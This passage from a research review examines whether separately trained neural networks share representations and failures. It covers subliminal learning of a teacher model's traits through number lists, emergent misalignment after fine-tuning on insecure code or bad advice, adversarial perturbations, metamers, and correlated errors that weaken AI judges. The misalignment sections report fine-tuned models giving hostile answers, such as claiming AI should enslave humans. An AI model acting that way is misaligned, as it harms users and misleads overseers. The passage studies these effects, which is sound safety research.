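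Kumar and colleagues describe their networks as a toy domain and an analogy for large models. In their first example from a language model, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 instead of 9 for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This fits the idea that the model counted different objects in different ways, but three trials with a model from 2020 are weak evidence. The researchers note that such errors may disappear in larger models even if the internals remain fractured, which makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

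If large models have fractured representations, they could still make the same errors. Kumar and colleagues expect fracturing mainly where training data are sparse. Models trained on the same web pages have the same gaps in their data, so they could fail on the same questions even if their internal representations differ.

### Subliminal learning

Starting weights matter in a different way when one model learns from another's output. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that have no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with this design:

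1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. Train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before, even though its new training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It occurred mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

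A short calculation shows why shared starting weights should help. Suppose that both models have the same weights and that the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change Δ. On any input, its outputs change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The inner product of the two changes is

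Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. If the teacher's change was a small step towards a preference for cats, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers cannot, to a first approximation, move the student away from that preference. This is not guaranteed when the two models have different starting weights, because their outputs then differ for many other reasons.

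This guarantee covers only one small step, and the student may hardly move. And in the design above, the teacher's trait comes from an instruction rather than a change of weights.

### How fragile the transfer is

Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight tables and adds to each one the product of two much smaller tables. The rank is the size of the dimension the two smaller tables share, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer.

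The prompt mattered just as much. Qwen's standard instructions begin by telling the model that it is Qwen. The researchers replaced this name, or removed the instructions, in training or in testing. The table shows how often Qwen students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves, compared with 8.9% before training:

| Training prompt | Test prompt | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
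| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

A student model trained under the name ChatGPT chose wolves almost every time under that name and almost never under the name Qwen. Most of the effect remained when the researchers switched on the trained changes only at the word "Qwen" in the standard prompt, and it almost disappeared when they switched off the changes only at that word.

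Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA and the training context. Their evidence supports this well for the open models they tested, but less certainly for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The results suggest that model-specific structure carries these traits. If the numbers contained a universal code for "loves cats", any capable student should be able to learn the trait from them, whatever its base model. One explanation, proposed by Zur and others, is that some words and numbers are entangled within a model, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely. The linked numbers would depend on the model's weights, so another model could relate cats, dogs and wolves in the same way without having the same accidental links to numbers.

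Models can therefore have similar representations without traits transferring between them. *Plato's Key* transferred knowledge about countries between separately trained models, but only after fitting a map between them. A student trained on lists of numbers has no such map. The practical concern is greatest for models with a common base, because filtering out every mention of a trait may not stop it from transferring from one to another.

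### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared large models trained on truly separate datasets. Such datasets would need different sources, such as text from communities with little contact, or records of one synthetic world made by simulated observers that notice different things. Splitting the web at random would not be enough, because the same people would have written both halves.

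Researchers would train several large models on each collection, using the same architecture, objective and amount of data but different seeds. Pairs of models trained on the same collection would show how much similarity to expect from shared data. If the shared-structure explanation is right, pairs trained on different collections should approach that level of similarity as the models improve, but a gap should remain if the shared-training explanation is right.

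The researchers could also plant a false regularity in one collection, such as snow behind every wolf, and leave it out of the other. If the two groups of models had similar representations but only the first group failed on wolves without snow, that would show that similar representations do not imply a shared blind spot. Planting the same regularity in both collections would test whether separately trained models reliably learn the same mistake, and whether any similarity score detects it.

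## How separately trained models behave on unfamiliar inputs

Good models agree on familiar inputs largely because they are correct. Two classifiers that each answer 95% of a test correctly must give the same answer on at least 90% of it, however different they are internally. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence that they share blind spots.

Separately trained models are less accurate on inputs unlike their training data, so high accuracy no longer forces them to agree. Testing whether they fail on the same unfamiliar inputs therefore gives much better evidence about shared blind spots than measuring their agreement on familiar ones.

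Inputs can be unfamiliar to different degrees. A photograph redrawn in the style of a painting is slightly unfamiliar to an image classifier, while a large organic molecule is very unfamiliar to a model trained on crystals. This difference may explain some of the apparent conflicts in the evidence.

### Scientific models on unfamiliar structures

The clearest evidence of shared failure comes from chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared the last hidden layers of 59 models. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, others take the positions of its atoms in space, and others take protein sequences. A few are ordinary language models.

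Most of the models that read atomic positions were trained on OMat24, a collection of inorganic materials, so it served as the familiar data. The better a model predicted the energy of these materials, the more its representation resembled that of the best model, UMA Medium. The representations of weak models had little in common even with each other. Training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to EqV2, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same data, than to an eSEN model trained on another collection.

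The pattern reversed on OMol25, a dataset that includes large, complex molecules. Almost all the models did poorly on it, yet their representations contained nearly the same information, and the representations grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models collapse onto representations that leave out what matters about these molecules.

Their main evidence is a measure called information imbalance. For each item, find its nearest neighbour in network f and look up that neighbour's rank in network g, where the closest item has rank 1. With n items,

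Δ(f → g) = (2/n) × average rank in g of the nearest neighbour in f

The result is close to 0 if f's nearest neighbours are also among the nearest in g, and about 1 if their ranks in g are random. On the unfamiliar molecules, the result was low in both directions for most pairs of models. A score that compares all distances also showed more similarity on these molecules than on familiar materials.

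But the models agreed less on each molecule's 25 nearest neighbours. The two results are compatible. If the nearest neighbour in one model typically ranked 500th among 50,000 molecules in another, the information imbalance would be only 0.02, but the two models would share almost none of their 25 nearest neighbours. The models therefore seem to arrange the unfamiliar molecules similarly at a coarse level but differ on which ones are closest together.

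The models share this weakness, but they don't necessarily make the same errors. Two models that both miss an important feature of a molecule could still predict different wrong energies for it. UMA and several others had also trained on molecules, so the molecules were familiar to some of the models.

A model that differs from the rest can be hard to interpret. In the same study, the model MACE-OFF predicted energies well on QM9, a collection of small molecules, but was unlike the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and they point out that Orb V3, the family the other models resembled, does much better on a broader test. But MACE-OFF was trained on small molecules, while most of the models it differed from were trained on materials, so its difference may partly reflect more relevant training. Similarity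 to the majority is weak evidence of quality when the majority is working outside its training data.

### Small changes that mislead several networks

People can also construct unfamiliar inputs on purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A perturbation computed for one network often also causes errors in separately trained networks, even ones with different architectures.

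In 2019, Ilyas and others offered an explanation for why the same perturbation can mislead separately trained networks. They altered photographs slightly so that a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and then labelled each picture with the mistaken answer. A new network trained only on these pictures classified many ordinary photographs correctly, even though its training labels had looked wrong to a person. The perturbations must therefore contain faint patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Separately trained networks learn these patterns from the data, so a perturbation that exploits them can mislead all of the networks. Consistent with this explanation, the architectures that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also misled most often by perturbations from another network.

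On this explanation, the networks share a failure because they have all correctly found the same faint patterns in their training data. The failure is a blind spot because these patterns are easy to tamper with and people don't rely on them. Training on more photographs of the same kind would not remove the blind spot, since the patterns would predict the right answer in those too.

### Narrow training with broad effects

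Language models can also generalize from narrow training in the same unintended way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each containing only code with a security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers (harmful or hostile ones, as judged by another model) to selected everyday questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning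 on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

The effect appears in several model families, but at very different rates. It reached about 50% in GPT-4.1 and was nearly absent in weaker OpenAI models. Betley and colleagues review later experiments that found the same effect in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. The rates reached 40%, and they rose with model size in every family except Gemma. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a version of Qwen that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so safety training cannot be the only cause.

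Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the models do not pursue any particular goal, but it is still misgeneralization in the broader sense. Models from several developers all go wrong in the same direction, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation. The models all learned from similar text, in which a person who secretly gives harmful advice often has bad intentions elsewhere too. The shared direction could come from that text, from a real regularity in how people behave, or from both.

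Rates of misaligned answers are hard to compare across studies because the questions and judging methods differ. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates for three fine-tuned models that each answered the same 168 questions eight times. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on financial advice 34.5%, and the one trained on sports advice 27.3%.

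That study also tested whether the three models favoured the same bad answers after fine-tuning. It used pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one acceptable, and measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the acceptable one. Each model shifted towards the misaligned answer on nine of ten held-out validation pairs, and the average shifts were almost equal (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290). Training on different bad advice thus produced similar preferences. However, ten pairs is a very small sample, and the medical model generated all the answers, so the test could miss bad answers that only the other two models favour.

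### What determines where the misbehaviour appears

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment depends closely on the fine-tuning data and that how far it spreads is predictable. They fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models in 12 combinations of model and dataset, then tested the resulting models on 822 prompts from real conversations that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They also measured how far each prompt's representation in the original model was from the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts.

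The closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes noise and probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. With the three advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly. Open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code.

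Similar representations could cause separately trained models to misgeneralize in the same way. If two models represent the same prompts as similar to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning both on that data should affect their answers to those prompts. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same prompts produce the most harmful answers in different model families after fine-tuning.

Within one model, however, similar misbehaviour can have different internal causes. Soligo and others had reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad advice changed along nearly the same internal direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues found the same for similar kinds of data but not for insecure code:

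| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it misbehave more often, while removing its own direction made it misbehave less. When the researchers rewrote advice data as code, or code data as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. A safeguard built on one internal direction may therefore fail on a model that learned a similar fault from different data.

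Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether the path of training matters by fine-tuning on one narrow dataset with various learning schedules. They hoped that some runs would learn the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well or better, they found no strong examples of better behaviour on other questions. This suggests that the data and the starting model influence the outcome more than chance does, though it doesn't rule out a better-behaved solution.

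### One hundred runs of the same model

In other cases, chance matters a great deal. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data. All the runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On 9,815 test items from the same source as the training data, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% across runs.

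The researchers then used HANS, a diagnostic test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the runs, where guessing would give 50%. The training data had apparently left open how much to rely on the shortcut, so small random differences between the runs determined how much each model did.

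McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different weight settings that fit the training data about equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later support for this idea from Juneja and others, who found that runs that handled unfamiliar sentences relatively well and runs that failed on them lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings with low training error, and moving from one basin to another means passing through settings with higher error.

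The 100 runs also shared many failures. Even the best run was only modestly better than guessing when subject and object changed places, and the runs performed similarly on five of the six main categories in HANS. On the ordinary test, all 100 runs were wrong on the same 526 items. Some of these items probably have the wrong label, and others require counting or factual knowledge, such as the length of a forearm. In several, the two sentences share most of their words, which McCoy and colleagues take as further evidence that all the runs had learned the shortcut to some extent.

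Their figures also imply that, in a typical pair of runs, when one run was wrong on an ordinary test item (a familiar kind of input), the other was wrong too at least three quarters of the time. The two runs gave the same label on 93.1% of these items, so exactly one of them was wrong on at most 6.9%. Each was wrong on about 16%, so both must have been wrong on at least 12.5% (16 minus half of 6.9), compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent.

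Models trained from different seeds can score differently without differing in ability, because a small test adds noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test. The 15% of runs that did best on one set of questions were only 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger model, whose fine-tuning is less stable, the corresponding standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points. This kind of noise is much too small to explain a range from 0% to 66%.

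BERT is small and old by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 100 runs of a leading language model. Larger models may have learned enough about grammar to avoid this shortcut, but chance could still affect any behaviour that their training data don't determine.

### Images that only one network treats as equivalent

Researchers can also search for inputs on which networks differ. Like the images generated for invariance-aware stitching, a model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural input. Comparing the two inputs shows which differences have little effect on that layer's activity.

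In 2023, Feather and others made metamers for more than a dozen vision models and asked people to sort the images into 16 kinds of object. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could still recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Metamers of spoken words from two hearing models gave a similar result. Training networks to resist adversarial perturbations made the images more recognisable than the other methods did, though a gap remained.

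Both people and other networks have trouble recognising a network's metamers, which are images it treats as equivalent to a natural image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that metamers from the late layers of standard networks were hard for every other network tested. So when a network treats a noisy image as equivalent to a cat, this is often peculiar to that network rather than a way of seeing that all networks share.

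*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading with images made for several networks at once. The program switched networks every few steps, so the image had to match all of them. These metamers could look natural and recognisable even when they matched late layers, while those made for a single network did not. An image that several networks all represent as a cat apparently looks more like a cat to people than one made for a single network.

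However, the result depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* also describes a search for pictures that are much further from the original than metamers are but that the network still treats as equivalent. Other networks classified these pictures far better than they classified late-layer metamers. Networks therefore ignore some of the same differences between pictures, and a metamer search tends to find differences that they do not all ignore. Metamers show that individual networks have blind spots, but not how often ordinary inputs would expose them.

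Adversarial perturbations that transfer between networks seem to exploit patterns that help with the training data, which all the networks therefore tend to learn. Metamers from late layers seem to exploit differences that don't help with the training data, so each network can ignore different ones. No experiment described here tests this directly, but it would explain why these perturbations mislead many networks while the metamers fool mainly the network they were made for.

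### Similarity on altered photographs

Differences between separately trained models also appear on less extreme inputs. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, using four architectures. They aligned each pair with a Procrustes rotation, then measured the correlation on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 17 sets of altered images.

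In the early layers, the networks were about as similar on altered images as on ordinary ones. Kapoor and colleagues think this is because early layers detect edges and textures, which the altered images also contain. The networks diverged in later layers, where similarity was highest on the sets of images they still classified well and lowest on those they classified badly. Networks trained without labels showed the same difference between early and late layers.

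The two networks in each pair had the same data, objective and architecture, so any differences between them must have come from chance. Training had apparently kept their later layers similar on ordinary photographs. When the images were altered enough for the networks to start making mistakes, their representations also became less similar. The researchers tested altered images only on networks with the same architecture, so the result does not show how networks with different architectures diverge.

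Kapoor and colleagues also found that most of the similarity appeared during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. In small language models that differed only in seed, similarity peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models kept getting better at predicting text up to 300 billion. The researchers see this as evidence against the idea that networks converge because few solutions work well. They attribute most of the early convergence to the architecture and the statistics of the inputs, but acknowledge that their scores may miss later changes.

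These results seem to conflict with those of Edamadaka and colleagues, whose models became more alike in their overall arrangement of unfamiliar inputs. The likely reason is that the two studies' inputs differed in how unfamiliar they were. An altered photograph of a dog still contains much of what a classifier uses to recognise dogs, so two networks can respond to different remaining features. A large molecule may contain little that a model of crystals can use beyond crude properties, which models of the same design would represent similarly. The two studies also used different measures and kinds of network, so testing this explanation would require giving one set of networks increasingly unfamiliar inputs.

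An informal post on the forum LessWrong, *Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Beyond In-Distribution Data*, reports that convergence among image classifiers persists on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet. This is weak evidence for a universal representation because the pictures are still photographs, and networks can share many useful features of photographs even when the objects are new.

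### Failures due to data and failures due to chance

Repeated training can separate the effect of chance from that of everything the runs have in common. For a given input, let p be the probability that a new training run will fail on it. Two runs that differ only in their seed will then both fail with probability p². Averaged over many inputs, this becomes

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

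The first term is the expected overlap if all inputs were equally difficult. The second is large when nearly every run fails on some inputs and almost none fail on others. In the ordinary test of McCoy and colleagues, the first term is 0.026 and the total is at least 0.125, so most of the shared failure came from what the runs had in common, including the fine-tuning data, BERT's original weights and any mislabelled test items. When the subject and object were swapped, the runs differed much more, so chance had more influence.

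The same reasoning helps with the other cases, although none of those studies estimated p. Emergent misalignment appears in several model families and persists when the learning schedule changes, so it depends mostly on the fine-tuning data and on what the models had already learned, though its rate varies with the model. Perturbations that mislead many networks also seem to come from the data. The collapse on unfamiliar molecules depended more on architecture than on training data, so models of one design could share that weakness even if they were trained on different datasets. The seed caused the divergence on altered photographs and probably causes many of the differences that metamers expose.

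The protection gained from using several models depends on how likely each one is to fail. Suppose three runs vote on a question with two possible answers, and each run errs independently with the same probability. If that probability is 20%, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If it is 80%, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time, so voting makes failure more likely than with a single run. Retraining with new seeds therefore protects against mistakes that most runs avoid, but not against those that the data or the architecture make likely. At least one model has to differ in its data or design to expose mistakes of the second kind.

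Disagreement between models could also serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Kapoor and colleagues found that networks diverged most on the images they classified worst, which is encouraging. But on the least familiar molecules, most scientific models performed badly while agreeing on the coarse arrangement. A warning system that measured only overall similarity could miss such cases. Comparing immediate neighbours would be more likely to detect them, because the models agreed less about neighbours for these molecules than for familiar materials.

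## Errors that language models have in common

Engineers sometimes make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the result that most versions agree on. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with programs that people had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Language models from different companies may have the same problem, and researchers have begun to measure how often these models fail on the same inputs.

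### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare two models is to count the questions on which they give the same answer. But accurate models often agree just because both are right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and if they choose among the three wrong options at random, they match one time in three. Their expected agreement is

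0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653

Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy would agree on 33% of questions, and two with 90% accuracy would agree on 81%. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy even if the models have no faults in common.

Error correlation is the degree to which two models fail on the same items, or give the same wrong answer, beyond what their accuracies predict. A common correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest value it could have:

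corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models agree on 80% of the questions, their score is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree as often as unrelated models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

Very different pairs of models can produce the same 0.42. In hypothetical case A below, two models fail on exactly the same questions but never choose the same wrong answer. In case B, each model correctly answers half of the questions the other gets wrong, and both choose the same wrong answer on the rest.

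| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80% | 70% |
| Only one right | 0% | 20% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0% | 10% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20% | 0% |
| Corrected agreement | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Error consistency | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Agreement when both err | 0% | 100% |

Error consistency applies the same correction but counts only whether each model is right or wrong. Case A gets the worst possible score on this measure. Yet someone who compares the two models' answers to catch mistakes would prefer case A, because every mistake produces a disagreement. In case B, half of each model's mistakes go unnoticed. Measuring agreement when both models err captures this difference, but it doesn't show how often both err.

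### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's HELM, the rate for pairs drawn from 71 models was 60% on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

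Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the test questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two. Adding a second model from a different company therefore may not add much independence.

The researchers then estimated how much each shared feature adds to agreement when two models are both wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where the architecture was often unknown, sharing a developer added 2.2 points. Models of similar size also agreed more.

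Accuracy had a separate effect, with more accurate models agreeing more often when both were wrong. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed in these cases about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was about 5 percentage points. Choosing the best model from each of several companies could therefore produce a group that makes unusually similar mistakes.

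### Capability and similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Their score, CAPA, uses the correction in the worked example but replaces single answers with the probabilities that each model gives to the options. For each question, the observed agreement is

Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, but the models are nearly the same, and this formula gives an agreement of 0.50 instead of 0.

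The formula can give a pair of models a higher agreement score just because both are more confident. Two identical models that always split their probability evenly between two options have an agreement of only 0.5, while two identical models that always put all their probability on one option have an agreement of 1.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose strongly with accuracy on both of the tests they used. The models' growing confidence could explain part of this rise, but Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, and Kim and colleagues found a trend in the same direction using single answers. Question difficulty seemed to matter little, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models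 further trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this later training makes models more alike.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model judges another. Suppose a judge has no answer key and marks an answer as right whenever it matches its own. It then accepts wrong answers that it shares and rejects right answers that it missed:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share on which only the other model is right

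Kim and colleagues tested this kind of judging on HELM. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated models that were more accurate.

Goel and colleagues tested language models as judges of whether free-text answers were correct. Across nine judges and 39 other models, the score a judge gave a model correlated with how similar the two were, at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation comes from accuracy, because an accurate model tends to resemble an accurate judge. After they controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

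The study also found that a strong model learned less from a weaker model's labels when the two were more similar. Both findings are correlations. To show that similarity causes these effects, Goel and colleagues would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and they don't know how to do that.

### Wrong keys and attractive options

Models can also agree on an answer marked wrong because the test is flawed. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of these, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

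Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they can't explain most of the agreement. There were 160 questions that all 37 models missed, and on many of those the models gave different wrong answers. Every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

Faulty answer keys could distort the trend for more accurate models to make more similar errors. Suppose that 3% of a test's keys are wrong and that models usually give the true answer to those questions. Faulty keys would then account for about 6% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on half of all questions, but about 30% for a model marked wrong on a tenth. The apparent errors of better models would therefore look more alike even if their real errors did not. Ambiguous questions would have much the same effect if models tend to interpret them in the same way.

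Models also choose some wrong options more often than others. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Asking one model repeatedly would not have exposed these mistakes. If other models favor the same option, asking them won't expose the mistakes either, and the baseline of one match in three is too low.

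In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for attractive options in a newer set of 38 models. Each model answered the questions in ten tests five times. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every answer from one with every answer from the other, up to 25 comparisons per question. Among the comparisons in which at least one answer was wrong, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer. They used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway.

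Shared failures remained above this baseline, with a corrected score of roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The baseline assumes that the two models' failures are independent, so questions that are hard for every model still raise the score. The correction may also remove too much, because it discounts any wrong option that attracts nearly every model, whether that option is a cleverly written trap or reflects a misconception that all the models have learned.

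The study's main aim was to predict which models fail together. Tieman and Markou compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts, first separately and then joined in pairs. If two answers share patterns of wording, the joined text compresses into a smaller file. After the researchers removed the effect of which characters each model used, pairs with fewer shared patterns also had fewer shared failures. The corrected score for shared failures fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the least similar. The correlation between difference in wording patterns and shared failures was negative on all ten tests but weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning.

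Models can also make the same mistakes because they share training data. In later training, they can pick up the same habits if their developers use similar methods or train them on text that another model wrote. These mistakes would be real faults in the models, unlike apparent mistakes caused by a wrong answer key, but they don't require the models' internal representations to be alike.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

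Different language models can give similar answers to requests that have no single right answer, though these are not necessarily errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their text-encoder vectors. Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

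Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers leave open whether the similarity comes from the original training data, later training or text that other models wrote.

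*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these scores lack a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. The current version of the Hivemind paper accepts that the lower figure is only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in the original study, which used a setting meant to make the answers more varied. Part of the effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggests.

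They also re-examined the metaphors in answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. About 90% of these answers mentioned a river. There were many other ideas, but each was rare, with weaving appearing in only 3% of answers. Unusual instructions, such as asking the model to be a poet known for startling images, made the vectors more varied but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

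Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers than the models did. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models could be repeating a common human choice. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but did not use them, because they suspected that most had come from language models.

Similar answers to creative requests are also poor evidence of shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou used the same 100 requests and found no clear link between how similar two models' answers were in meaning and how often the models failed together on other tests.

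### Forecasts and the effective number of models

Forecasts need a different measure because they are probabilities, not choices between options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise".

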